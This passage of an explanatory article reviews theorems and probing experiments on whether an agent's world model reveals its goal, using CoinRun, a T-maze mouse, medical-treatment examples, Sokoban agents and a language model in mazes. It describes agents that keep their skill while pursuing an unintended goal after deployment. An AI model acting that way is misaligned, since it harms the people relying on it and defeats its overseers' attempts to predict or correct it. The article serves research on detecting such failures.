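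Cifuentes's proof also shows how narrow the tested skill can be. In the partially observed version, an agent can do as well as possible on the test goals by judging well once, at the start, which alternative is more likely, and then moving at random. Random movement works because the goals have no time limit. A maze agent that heads efficiently for the wrong corner has a very different skill. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for delay might make the result false, and shows that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than to the true state.

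### Agents that adapt to changed environments

Theorem 1 keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. In CoinRun, the agent's designers kept the intended goal and changed the environment by moving the coin. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) contains an earlier theorem about changes of this kind, and one of its examples is moving objects in a reinforcement learning environment.

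"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" considers an agent that makes a single decision to maximize a known utility, a number that measures how well things turn out. The environment is a set of variables connected by cause and effect. A shift changes one or more of these variables, and the agent learns which shift has happened but can't retrain. If the agent chooses optimally under every such shift, and under random mixtures of them, an investigator can almost always reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect the utility. The investigator does this by varying the mixture of shifts and finding where the agent's decision changes. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the optimum by a small amount δ, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

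Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Richens and colleagues later showed that an agent needs more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals. Suppose an agent can predict the temperature of a room and the reading on a thermometer in it. That may be all it needs to know to achieve any goal involving the two. But if someone breaks the thermometer, the agent also needs to know that the temperature causes the reading and not the other way round.

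The 2024 theorem has two important limits. It assumes that the agent can cope with shifts in every variable, which is a demanding condition. The proof also excludes tasks in which the agent's actions affect the utility by changing the environment, so it covers diagnosis from a fixed set of symptoms but not walking through a maze. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to the excluded tasks.

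Even if it does, it will reveal little about what a misgeneralizing agent knows of the intended goal. The CoinRun agent has high regret after the shift when measured by whether it gets the coin, so it fails the theorem's condition. It may do very well when measured by whether it reaches the end of the level, and the theorem would then imply that it knows about whatever affects reaching the end, such as pits and enemies. The coin doesn't affect this, so the agent's competence would be no evidence that it knew anything about coins.

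### Models that are accurate in places

A single failure rate for all goals is also unrealistic for long sequences, because small shortfalls compound. An agent that is 99% as reliable as the best policy on each sub-goal is only 37% as reliable on a hundred independent ones in a row. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *World Models in Pieces*. If an imperfect agent's choices depend only on the current state and the goal, then for any permitted failure rate below 100%, the agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

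They therefore test one transition at a time. Their algorithm makes the agent choose between having the transition occur exactly *r* times and exactly *r* + 1 times in *n* attempts. The choices narrow down the range of probabilities that could explain the agent's behaviour. If the true probability falls within this range, the algorithm certifies the transition, and the error of the estimate is at most

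(1 / (1 − 2δ)) × [ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ],

for δ below one half. For small failure rates this is a large improvement. In one of their comparisons at *n* = 100, the maximum error was 0.67%, against 5.31% under the earlier theorem. But the second term doesn't shrink as goals get longer. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, it alone contributes 3.1 percentage points.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether certified transitions are the ones an agent can rely on. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. An overall success rate would not show this difference between the two tasks.

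Certification needs the true transition probability as a reference, from a simulator or from recorded data, so it can't be used in an environment that nobody understands. If a transition fails certification, the agent may have the wrong model of it or may have planned badly, and certification doesn't show which. An investigator can't fill these gaps by finding a model that makes the agent's behaviour look sensible. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment in which it would have performed well.

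An agent's knowledge can be uneven, which matters for goal misgeneralization. The agent may model the routes its training goals required very well and everything else poorly. Nayebi makes the point more generally, noting that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between situations that its goals never test.

### Agents trained on one task

The agents in CoinRun and the cheese maze had no input for a goal, so an investigator can't offer them the either-or choice that the extraction algorithm needs to start. They did train on many different levels, and finding a corner through a new set of walls each time is somewhat like receiving a new task. Richens and colleagues think other kinds of tasks would probably also be enough to prove their result, but they don't show that varied mazes with one fixed goal would be enough.

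A theorem about single-task agents gives an idea of how much weaker the guarantee becomes. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from seeing the optimal policy for one reward function. If the environment has *s* states and *m* actions, and the observer starts with no idea of the transition probabilities, the answer is exactly

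*s* log₂ *m* bits.

For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size that Richens and colleagues used, this is about 46 bits. The full transition function contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits can describe it only very roughly. The result assumes that the agent is optimal, has no memory and sees the full state.

An optimal policy carries the same amount of information about the environment for every reward function that isn't constant. A policy that is optimal for reaching a coin, for example, carries as much as one that is optimal for reaching a wall. Measuring how much information an agent's policy carries therefore can't show which of the two goals the agent is pursuing.

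These are minimum requirements, and an agent trained on one task may learn far more. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied had only one kind of puzzle to solve, yet it formed plans. To find out whether a particular single-task agent has a world model, researchers need to run experiments on its network.

AI systems that follow instructions are closer to what Theorem 1 requires, because users can give them many different goals, but they still won't be competent at every goal. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average over a fixed set of tasks, and derives a partial world model from that.

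### The goal as a premise

These proofs all show that an agent's policy contains certain information. Richens and colleagues state that they don't show that the agent uses this information, for example to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about the 2024 theorem, which leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. The algorithm can also miss knowledge, since an agent with an excellent world model but poor planning would make bad choices. Richens and colleagues note that a probe might find the model where their method fails.

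A more serious limitation for predicting misgeneralization is that the investigator must already know the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older procedures. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own algorithm derives the world model from a policy and a goal.

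If the algorithm assumes the wrong goal, it also infers the wrong world model. Suppose the robot at the sticky door had learned in training to take action A whatever the request. It would choose "at most *k* openings" every time, and the algorithm would report that the door never opens. The robot might know how often the door opens, but its behaviour would suggest that it didn't, because the same choices can fit more than one combination of goal and world model.

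## Why one world model is compatible with different goals

An accurate world model doesn't reveal an agent's goal. Suppose an investigator has used a probe to read the world model of the robot at the sticky door and knows that the model is accurate. Many goals are still possible, because an agent's choice depends both on what it expects to happen and on how much it values each result.

The standard decision rule keeps these two parts separate. An agent with world model P̂ and utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, takes the action

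*a*\* = arg max_*a* Σ_*s′* P̂(*s′* | *s*, *a*) U(*s′*).

An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its predicted probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. For longer tasks, it compares whole plans in the same way. Changing the utility function U does not change the predicted probabilities P̂. In PlaNet, for example, engineers could replace the reward model and keep the transition model.

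### A maze with two targets

A mouse is at the junction of a T-shaped maze, where it can turn left or right. The floor is slippery, so the mouse ends up in the arm it chose nine times out of ten and in the other arm one time in ten. Its world model contains exactly these probabilities. The mouse can see a piece of cheese and a lamp, which are both always in the right-hand arm during training. The designers want the mouse to reach the cheese. After training, they move the cheese to the left-hand arm and leave the lamp where it is.

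If reaching the target is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, the expected utilities are as follows.

| Situation | Goal | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Cheese | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Training | Lamp | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cheese moved | Cheese | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheese moved | Lamp | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In training, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the lamp behave identically and earn the same reward. Once the cheese moves, they turn in opposite directions. The lamp-seeker then has a regret of 0.8 under the intended goal and zero under its own. It has made no mistake about the maze, and a probe for the cheese's location could work equally well on both mice.

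A mouse could also value both the cheese and the lamp, the cheese at *w* and the lamp at 1 − *w*. In training, turning right is worth 0.9 for every *w* from 0 to 1. With the cheese on the left, turning left is worth 0.1 + 0.8*w* and turning right is worth 0.9 − 0.8*w*, so the mouse goes for the cheese only if *w* is above one half. We can't infer anything about *w* from the mouse's training behaviour or its world model.

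### When training is ambiguous between goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. They describe an environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, some of which are the agent's decisions and one of which is its utility. A distribution σ specifies how the variables behave, so moving the cheese changes the distribution. Training uses some set *S* of distributions. An agent is "robustly capable" on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on every one of them. They then define three terms:

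- Goal-environment ambiguity: training is ambiguous between the training objective U and another utility function Ũ if, for every σ in *S*, the two have the same set of optimal policies.
- Substantial divergence: Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some distribution on which every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U.
- Goal misgeneralization: an agent misgeneralizes its goal on new distributions if it is robustly capable for U on *S*, but on the new distributions it is robustly capable for some other Ũ and very suboptimal for U.

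Their Lemma 1 concerns a training procedure that may output any agent that is robustly capable in training. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the procedure may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof constructs such an agent:

1. Take an agent that has a correct world model and is optimal for Ũ on every distribution, including those outside training.
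2. Because training is ambiguous, this agent's policies in training are also optimal for U. It is therefore one of the agents that the procedure may output.
3. Because Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is a distribution on which the agent does very badly by U. That distribution must lie outside *S*, since the agent is optimal for U everywhere in *S*.
4. The agent is still optimal for Ũ there, so it has kept its skill and is using it for the wrong goal.

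The lamp-seeking mouse is an agent of this kind. The agent in the proof has a correct world model, so even perfect knowledge of the environment doesn't guarantee that an agent has the intended goal.

The lemma, which Friedl and colleagues label an impossibility result, shows that training *may* produce a misgeneralizing agent. This rules out a guarantee against misgeneralization but doesn't give its probability. The lemma also assumes that training is indifferent between equally capable agents, which they define to mean that either agent may result "for all the developers know". The "may" can therefore simply reflect the developers' ignorance. A procedure that always produced cheese-seekers could still count as indifferent if nobody knew that it did. The lemma also leaves out the biases of real training procedures, which favour some goals over others.

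Their example of a procedure that isn't indifferent is one that continues until the agent passes a capability threshold. This would screen out a mouse that bumps into walls, but not the lamp-seeker, which performs as well in training as any agent can.

Goals can also misgeneralize when training is not strictly ambiguous, as in the mazes where Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position near the corner. An agent that always went to the corner was not optimal in that training, so the lemma doesn't cover it, but its failure in new mazes looks the same as when training is ambiguous.

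### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

An outside observer usually knows neither the agent's world model nor its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much such an observer can predict. The observer sees the agent's decisions in training, along with their circumstances and results, and assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility under some causal world model.

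They also assume "grounding", which means that the agent's model is right about the effects of its decisions in the training environment. For every decision *d*,

P̂_*d*(*V*) = P_*d*(*V*),

where *V* is the set of all the variables, including the utility *Y*, which lies between 0 and 1. P̂ is the agent's model and P is the real environment. Grounding does not determine what the model predicts for conditions outside training.

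The observer wants to know which of two decisions, *d* and *d*′, the agent will favour after a shift σ. Bellot and colleagues define the "preference gap" as

Δ = E_P̂[*Y* | σ, *d*, *c*] − E_P̂[*Y* | σ, *d*′, *c*],

where *c* is what the agent observes when it decides. If Δ is positive, the agent prefers *d*. The observer can't calculate Δ directly without the agent's model, but can find its lowest value among all the models that fit the training data. If even the lowest value is above zero, every such model favours *d*, and the observer can be sure that the agent won't choose *d*′. An agent is "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

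Theorem 1 covers shifts in which something sets a variable *Z* to a known value *z*. In the simplest case, *Y* is either 0 or 1 and the agent observes nothing before deciding. The lowest possible gap is then

min Δ = P_*d*(*Z* = *z*, *Y* = 1) + P_*d*′(*Z* = *z*, *Y* = 0) − 1.

If this is zero or less, the observer can't use *d* to rule out *d*′. The theorem is exact, so there is always a world model that reaches the lowest value and fits everything the observer has seen.

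### Two treatments and a second drug

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. *Y* is 1 if a biomarker shows that the patient is healthy after treatment. *Z* describes the patient's blood pressure and is 1 in 40% of patients in training. For these patients, treatment 1 always works, while treatment 0 works half the time. The system then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which sets *Z* to 1 in all of them.

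The observer knows what the system expects for the 40% of patients who would have had *Z* = 1 anyway. Treatment 1 helps all of them and treatment 0 helps half, so this group contributes 0.2 to treatment 1's lead across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond when *Z* is 1. The system's model might predict that treatment 0 helps all of them and treatment 1 helps none, or the reverse. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8.

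A lower bound of −0.4 means that the observer can't exclude a world model in which treatment 1 does worse than treatment 0 by 40 percentage points. It does not mean that the system dislikes treatment 1. Since both bounds are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. The lowest possible bound is −1, which the observer could have stated before seeing any data.

Bellot and colleagues also give two complete world models that produce identical training data. For patients on the second drug, one predicts that 80% will be healthy with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. The other predicts 40% with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. Two systems with the same goal will therefore choose opposite treatments if each plans with a different one of these models.

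The observer could be sure that the system would choose treatment 1 if a larger share of patients in training had *Z* = 1. If these patients made up more than two thirds of the training population, and each treatment's success rate among them stayed the same, the lower bound for treatment 1 would rise above zero.

### Adding a proxy goal

So far the observer has known that the system's utility is the biomarker *Y*. Bellot and colleagues next suppose that the system instead maximizes its own measure of health, *Y*\*, which the observer can't see. The observer knows only that when the biomarker shows a healthy patient, the system's measure agrees with probability at least α:

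P_*d*(*Y*\* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *Z* = *z*) ≥ α.

The lower bound for each treatment becomes α × P_*d*(*Z* = 1, *Y* = 1) − 1. At α = 0.9 this gives 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for treatment 0.

| What the observer knows about the system's utility | Lower bound, 1 preferred to 0 | Lower bound, 0 preferred to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It is the biomarker | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| It is a proxy with α = 0.9 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
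| Nothing links it to the biomarker (α = 0) | −1 | −1 |

Even at α = 1, the bound for treatment 1 would be −0.6, not −0.4, because the condition covers only patients who are healthy by the biomarker. Some of the other patients could also be healthy by the system's measure.

Friedl and colleagues note that this analysis covers only proxies that are correlated with the real utility "under distributional shifts". The calculation is less restrictive because it uses α only in the training environment and allows the proxy and the biomarker to diverge completely in the 60% of patients whose *Z* the drug changes. Allowing this divergence is also why the bounds are so weak.

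Bellot and colleagues don't work out what happens if the observer can also read the system's model of the disease, but the answer follows from their numbers. Suppose the system's model is the one that predicts 80% healthy patients with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. If the observer also knows that the utility is the biomarker, they can calculate that the gap is exactly 0.6 and predict that the system will choose treatment 1, which they couldn't do without reading the model.

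If the observer knows only that α was 0.9 in training, reading this model doesn't help. The lower bound for treatment 1 stays at −0.64, because the model predicts how many new patients the biomarker will count as healthy, but not how many the proxy will. The observer needs a further assumption about the goal. For example, suppose the proxy agrees with the biomarker for at least 90% of healthy patients and at least 90% of the others, under either treatment, and still does in the new population. Treatment 1 then scores at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on the proxy, while treatment 0 scores at most 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. The gap is at least 0.44, so the observer can again predict treatment 1.

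### Shifts that nobody has specified

Designers often know that deployment will differ from training without knowing exactly how. Theorem 3 covers an agent that learns that some variables will behave differently, but not how. The observer then can't rule out any decision in any circumstances, whatever the training data. The preference gap can be anything from −1 to 1, even though the observer knows the agent's utility.

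The proof treats *Y* and *Z* as yes-or-no variables, so for a given treatment there are four types of patient: those who always recover, those who never do, those who recover only if *Z* = 1, and those who recover only if *Z* = 0. The training data don't determine how many patients are of each type. Any data can be fit by a model with no patients who always recover, and also by a model with no patients who never recover. In the first model, a shift could give every patient the wrong value of *Z*, so that nobody recovers. In the second, a shift could give every patient the right value, so that everyone recovers. If the agent's model predicts that everyone recovers under one treatment and nobody does under the other, the gap reaches its extreme.

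Some information about the shift narrows the range. In another version of the medical example, the system moves to an older population, and both the observer and the system know that *Z* = 1 for 90% of these patients. The lower bounds for patients with *Z* = 1 are then −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues also prove that when a shift sets variables to known values, observing the agent in more training environments where some of those variables already have those values gives bounds at least as good. An imperfect world model widens the range. If the system's training probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to about −0.55 and −0.88.

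All these results assume unlimited data from an agent that has tried every decision in training. They also assume no feedback loops among the variables, and Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important. The results therefore apply more directly to a single choice of treatment than to an agent that moves through a maze and changes its situation with every step.

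### Inferring the goal from behaviour

An investigator who knows an agent's world model might try to infer its goal from its behavior, which is the task of inverse reinforcement learning. The method works best when only the goal or only the world model is unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believe about the effects of serving in different directions. This was possible because the researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. When rewards and beliefs are both unknown, behavior doesn't determine a unique combination of the two without further restrictions.

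Knowing an agent's world model is not enough to identify its goal from its behaviour either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that more than one reward function fits an agent's behaviour, even with known transition probabilities and unlimited data. Some differences between these reward functions never affect which policies are optimal. For example, one function may equal another plus γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount on future rewards and Φ is a function of the state that is zero wherever the task ends. Other differences have no effect in training but can matter outside it. If an optimal agent never visits certain states in training, its behaviour shows only that the rewards there are not high enough to make a visit worthwhile.

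Agents with different reward functions can behave the same way until the transition probabilities change. Suppose that pressing a button opens either a red door or a green door, with equal probability. An agent that values the red door at 1 and the green door at 0 expects 0.5 from pressing it. An agent that values them at 0 and 1, or at 100 and −99, expects the same, so all three have equal reason to press it. If someone rewires the button so that it always opens the red door, pressing it is worth 1 to the first agent, 0 to the second and 100 to the third. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a reward function that fits all the behaviour in the old environment can imply any expected reward for the actions whose effects have changed. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as they do in this example.

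*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds that none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee that the inferred reward function still gives the right policies once the transition probabilities change. A new starting state causes no such problem if the observer knows the agent's policy in every state. Moving the cheese in the T-shaped maze changes only the starting state, but this result doesn't help an observer predict which way the mouse will turn, because the observer would already need to know what the mouse does when the cheese is on the left.

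Observing one expert in one environment is not enough to identify its reward function, but observing experts in several environments can help. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which experts who share a reward function but face different transition probabilities reveal that function up to an added constant. The candidate goals also have to lead to different behavior in at least some of the environments. In CoinRun's many training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior.

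### What knowledge of the world model adds

An investigator who knows an agent's world model can work out which action the agent would consider best for each candidate goal. Friedl and colleagues likewise say that an agent's subjective model can help predict its behaviour by showing which decisions are "subjectively optimal". Suppose the mouse's training fits the goals of reaching the cheese, reaching the lamp and reaching the right-hand arm. For each goal, the investigator can predict which way the mouse would turn in mazes it has never seen.

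| Candidate goal | Cheese left, lamp right | Cheese right, lamp left | Both left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Left | Right | Left |
| Lamp | Right | Left | Left |
| Right-hand arm | Right | Right | Right |

Using these predictions, the investigator can tell the three goals apart by testing the mouse in any two of the mazes. One maze isn't enough, because the mouse has only two choices. On the slippery floor, the investigator would have to repeat each test a few times or watch which way the mouse tries to turn. An investigator with a poor idea of the mouse's world model might misread the results, for example by mistaking a mouse that can't see the cheese for one that doesn't want it.

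A gap in the agent's knowledge can also rule out a goal. If the mouse's network contains no information about where the cheese is, the mouse can't be steering towards the cheese. But if a probe finds information about the cheese, the lamp and the layout of the maze, all three goals remain possible. The investigator then needs to test the mouse in a situation where the goals would lead to different behavior, or find separate evidence of which goal the mouse has.

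## Reading an agent's environment knowledge and plans

To predict what an agent would do under each candidate goal, an investigator needs to know what the agent believes about its situation. Researchers have tried to read these beliefs from several kinds of neural network. They have made the most progress with agents that play Sokoban, where they can decode an agent's plan dozens of moves ahead and often change it.

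### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a model-free agent whose network has three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers three times before each move, and each update is called a "tick".

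The researchers guessed that the agent might plan using two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

The answer to either can also be "never". Both facts concern the future, so the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the episode. Probes using only the agent's activations at that square predicted these labels far better than probes using the raw board at the same square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but the activation probes very little. The agent therefore seems to store its plan square by square.

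The decoded answers form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. These routes grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the agent first formed a direct route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box it planned to push to which target. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans matched its later behaviour better as the ticks went by.

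To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They made 25 levels in which the agent chose its own route and 25 in which it chose a route for a box, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction where the long route began. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random directions of similar size.

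| Layer edited | Agent rerouted | With random directions | Box rerouted | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between directions. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that the agent acts on the plans the probes decode.

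### Inside the planner

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent of the same type and tested it on harder levels. They did this partly because understanding how networks plan and represent objectives could help detect goal misgeneralization. Their probe for box movements predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

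The researchers found the agent's plan harder to change than to read. They scored their probes with F1, which penalizes both missed and false detections. The box probe scored 86.4 out of 100, and a probe for the agent's own movements scored 72.3. But edits based on the box probe produced the intended push in only 49.3% of cases, and edits based on the movement probe worked in 7.1%. The agent seemed to resist pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the three alternative directions, the rates rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. If they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

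They also looked for a stored estimate of how good each plan was, which could have revealed something about the agent's goal, but didn't find one.

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the network's weights as well as its activations. It found that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's hidden state directly record future moves. Each channel is a grid of activations with one number per square. In these 59 "path channels", a high number means that a box or the agent will move from that square in a particular direction. Erasing the information that the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

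The earlier probes gave weight to the path channels but also to channels that were merely correlated with the plan, which helps explain why editing with the probes worked less well. Directly editing the channels for the agent's movements succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for editing with the probe.

The weights between path channels encode how each action changes a position. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Taufeeque and colleagues consider these mechanisms part of a transition model, so this agent has at least part of a world model, although the theorems about agents with many goals don't cover it.

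The researchers also found a preference in the weights that differs from the training reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step, but the path channels don't record how long a route is. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this finding to make the agent take the longer one. They call the difference benign, but it is the closest that the Sokoban research has come to predicting misgeneralization from inside a network. They had to study how the agent chooses between plans, because knowing what it represented about the board would not have been enough.

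AI agents can now do parts of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and the research question from the study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung had co-written. The AI agents had no access to the paper or the internet. On average, they rediscovered 75.8% of the paper's 11 main findings. They did best at finding suitable facts to probe and worse at interventions, and they missed that the Sokoban agent plans in both directions.

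### Simulators that predict the next frame

Some networks, such as IRIS and DIAMOND, are designed as world models. They learn to simulate Atari games by predicting the next frame, and engineers use them to train agents. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong. The probes are scored by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

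In Breakout, the probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, and its vertical position with an R² of 0.58 and 0.57. Probes on raw pixels failed at both, so the simulators had made the ball's position easier to read. Probes could read the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from the simulators, but also from raw pixels, so those results are weak evidence of what the networks had learned. In Pong, which has fewer objects on screen, the R² for the ball was at least 0.95.

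Zhang then pushed IRIS's activations along the probe directions and found that larger pushes changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban interventions provide, because a large enough push in almost any direction might disturb a network's predictions. Zhang doesn't report comparing the probe directions with random ones or checking whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. The simulators also have no goals of their own, so the experiment can test only whether environment knowledge is readable.

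### A language model's map of a maze

Language models can also act as agents, but their knowledge is harder to extract. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as a grid of text symbols, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It reasoned in writing and then chose a single move up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes with only one route between any two points.

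The model could always see the whole grid, so its mistakes didn't come from hidden information. In open rooms every move was optimal, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

To find out what the model knew about the grid, the researchers recorded its activations at a few formatting tokens after the prompt. They used a probe to predict, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produced a decoded map.

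A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, classified about 70% of squares correctly. Its accuracy was highest on 11-by-11 grids, at 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The model may therefore store the map in a nonlinear form. But a nonlinear probe can also compute part of the map itself instead of reading it from the model, and Arghal and colleagues don't report the random-label control that would help rule this out for their maps.

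The maps are imprecise. The probe recognized the goal square 83–99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. The positions it predicted for the goal and the agent were, on average, less than two squares off. It was worse at recognizing walls, which matter a great deal in a maze. The probe's overall accuracy fell from about 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards.

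The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. Their best probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. It got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Researchers can decode far more from the Sokoban agents. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but the map and later moves harder.

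### Mistaken beliefs and wrong goals

Decoded maps offer a way to tell a mistaken belief from a wrong goal. Suppose an agent moves left when the goal square is to its right. If the decoded map shows the goal on the left, the agent may be trying to reach it but mistaken about its location. If the map shows the goal correctly, something else must explain the move, possibly a different goal.

Arghal and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called recovery, which is the percentage of wrong moves on the true grid that would have been optimal on the map decoded at that moment. Recovery averaged 57.9%. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from inaccurate representations of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

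The average is the mean of the results for five grid sizes, but recovery also varied widely with density. When the researchers grouped the grids by density instead, recovery, the share of mistakes that the measure explains, fell from 88.4% in the most open grids where the model made mistakes to 37.4% in the densest mazes, where it made the most mistakes.

Some wrong moves will also fit a decoded map by chance. There are only four possible moves, so if a map were unrelated to the model's beliefs and the best move on it were random, it would match a wrong move about 25% of the time. In an open room, two moves are often equally good, so the rate could approach 50%. Chance alone would therefore make recovery higher in open grids, which is the pattern Arghal and colleagues found.

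The real chance rate could be lower or higher than these figures. A decoded map that gives the correct best move can't explain a wrong move, which lowers the rate. But in a corridor the agent can only go forwards or back, so any map that puts the goal on the wrong side will explain a wrong move, which raises the rate. A proper control would measure how often the decoded map also explains wrong moves that the model could have made but didn't.

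The paper's appendix has no such control. It does report that, of the moves that were not optimal on the decoded map, 86.6% were optimal on the true grid for the smallest grids and 61.1% for the largest. Combined with the other results, these rates imply that on the largest grids, about 13% of all moves were optimal only on the decoded map and about 13% only on the true grid. On the smallest grids, about 1% were optimal only on the decoded map and about 9% only on the true grid.

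If the decoded map accurately showed the model's beliefs, and the model acted on them, the map should predict the model's moves better than the true grid does. Overall it did slightly worse, with 82.5% of moves optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true grid. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced a blurry map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the true grid did. But every extra candidate can make more moves count as optimal, so the fit would improve even if the maps were wrong.

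The 57.9% figure is therefore suggestive, but it can't be read as the share of failures that mistaken beliefs caused.

### Correcting the belief

A stronger test would change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes too. Arghal and colleagues tried this with activation patching. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying activations from a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them from all layers at once always did, as long as the researchers copied them at the grid's tokens or just before the answer.

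Arghal and colleagues could read the map of the grid from a single layer, but they found no way to steer the model by changing one layer. The model may spread its information about the grid across many layers, as they suggest. But copying every layer replaces so much of the model's computation that it doesn't show whether the decoded map influences the model's choice.

Researchers have had more success with driving models. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used one probe to read a driving model's prediction of where a nearby car would go, and another to read the model's own planned path from a later layer. They then edited the prediction, in some scenes making the other car cross the model's path and in others replacing a wrong prediction with the correct one. The decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for a second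 and 40 of 64 for a third.

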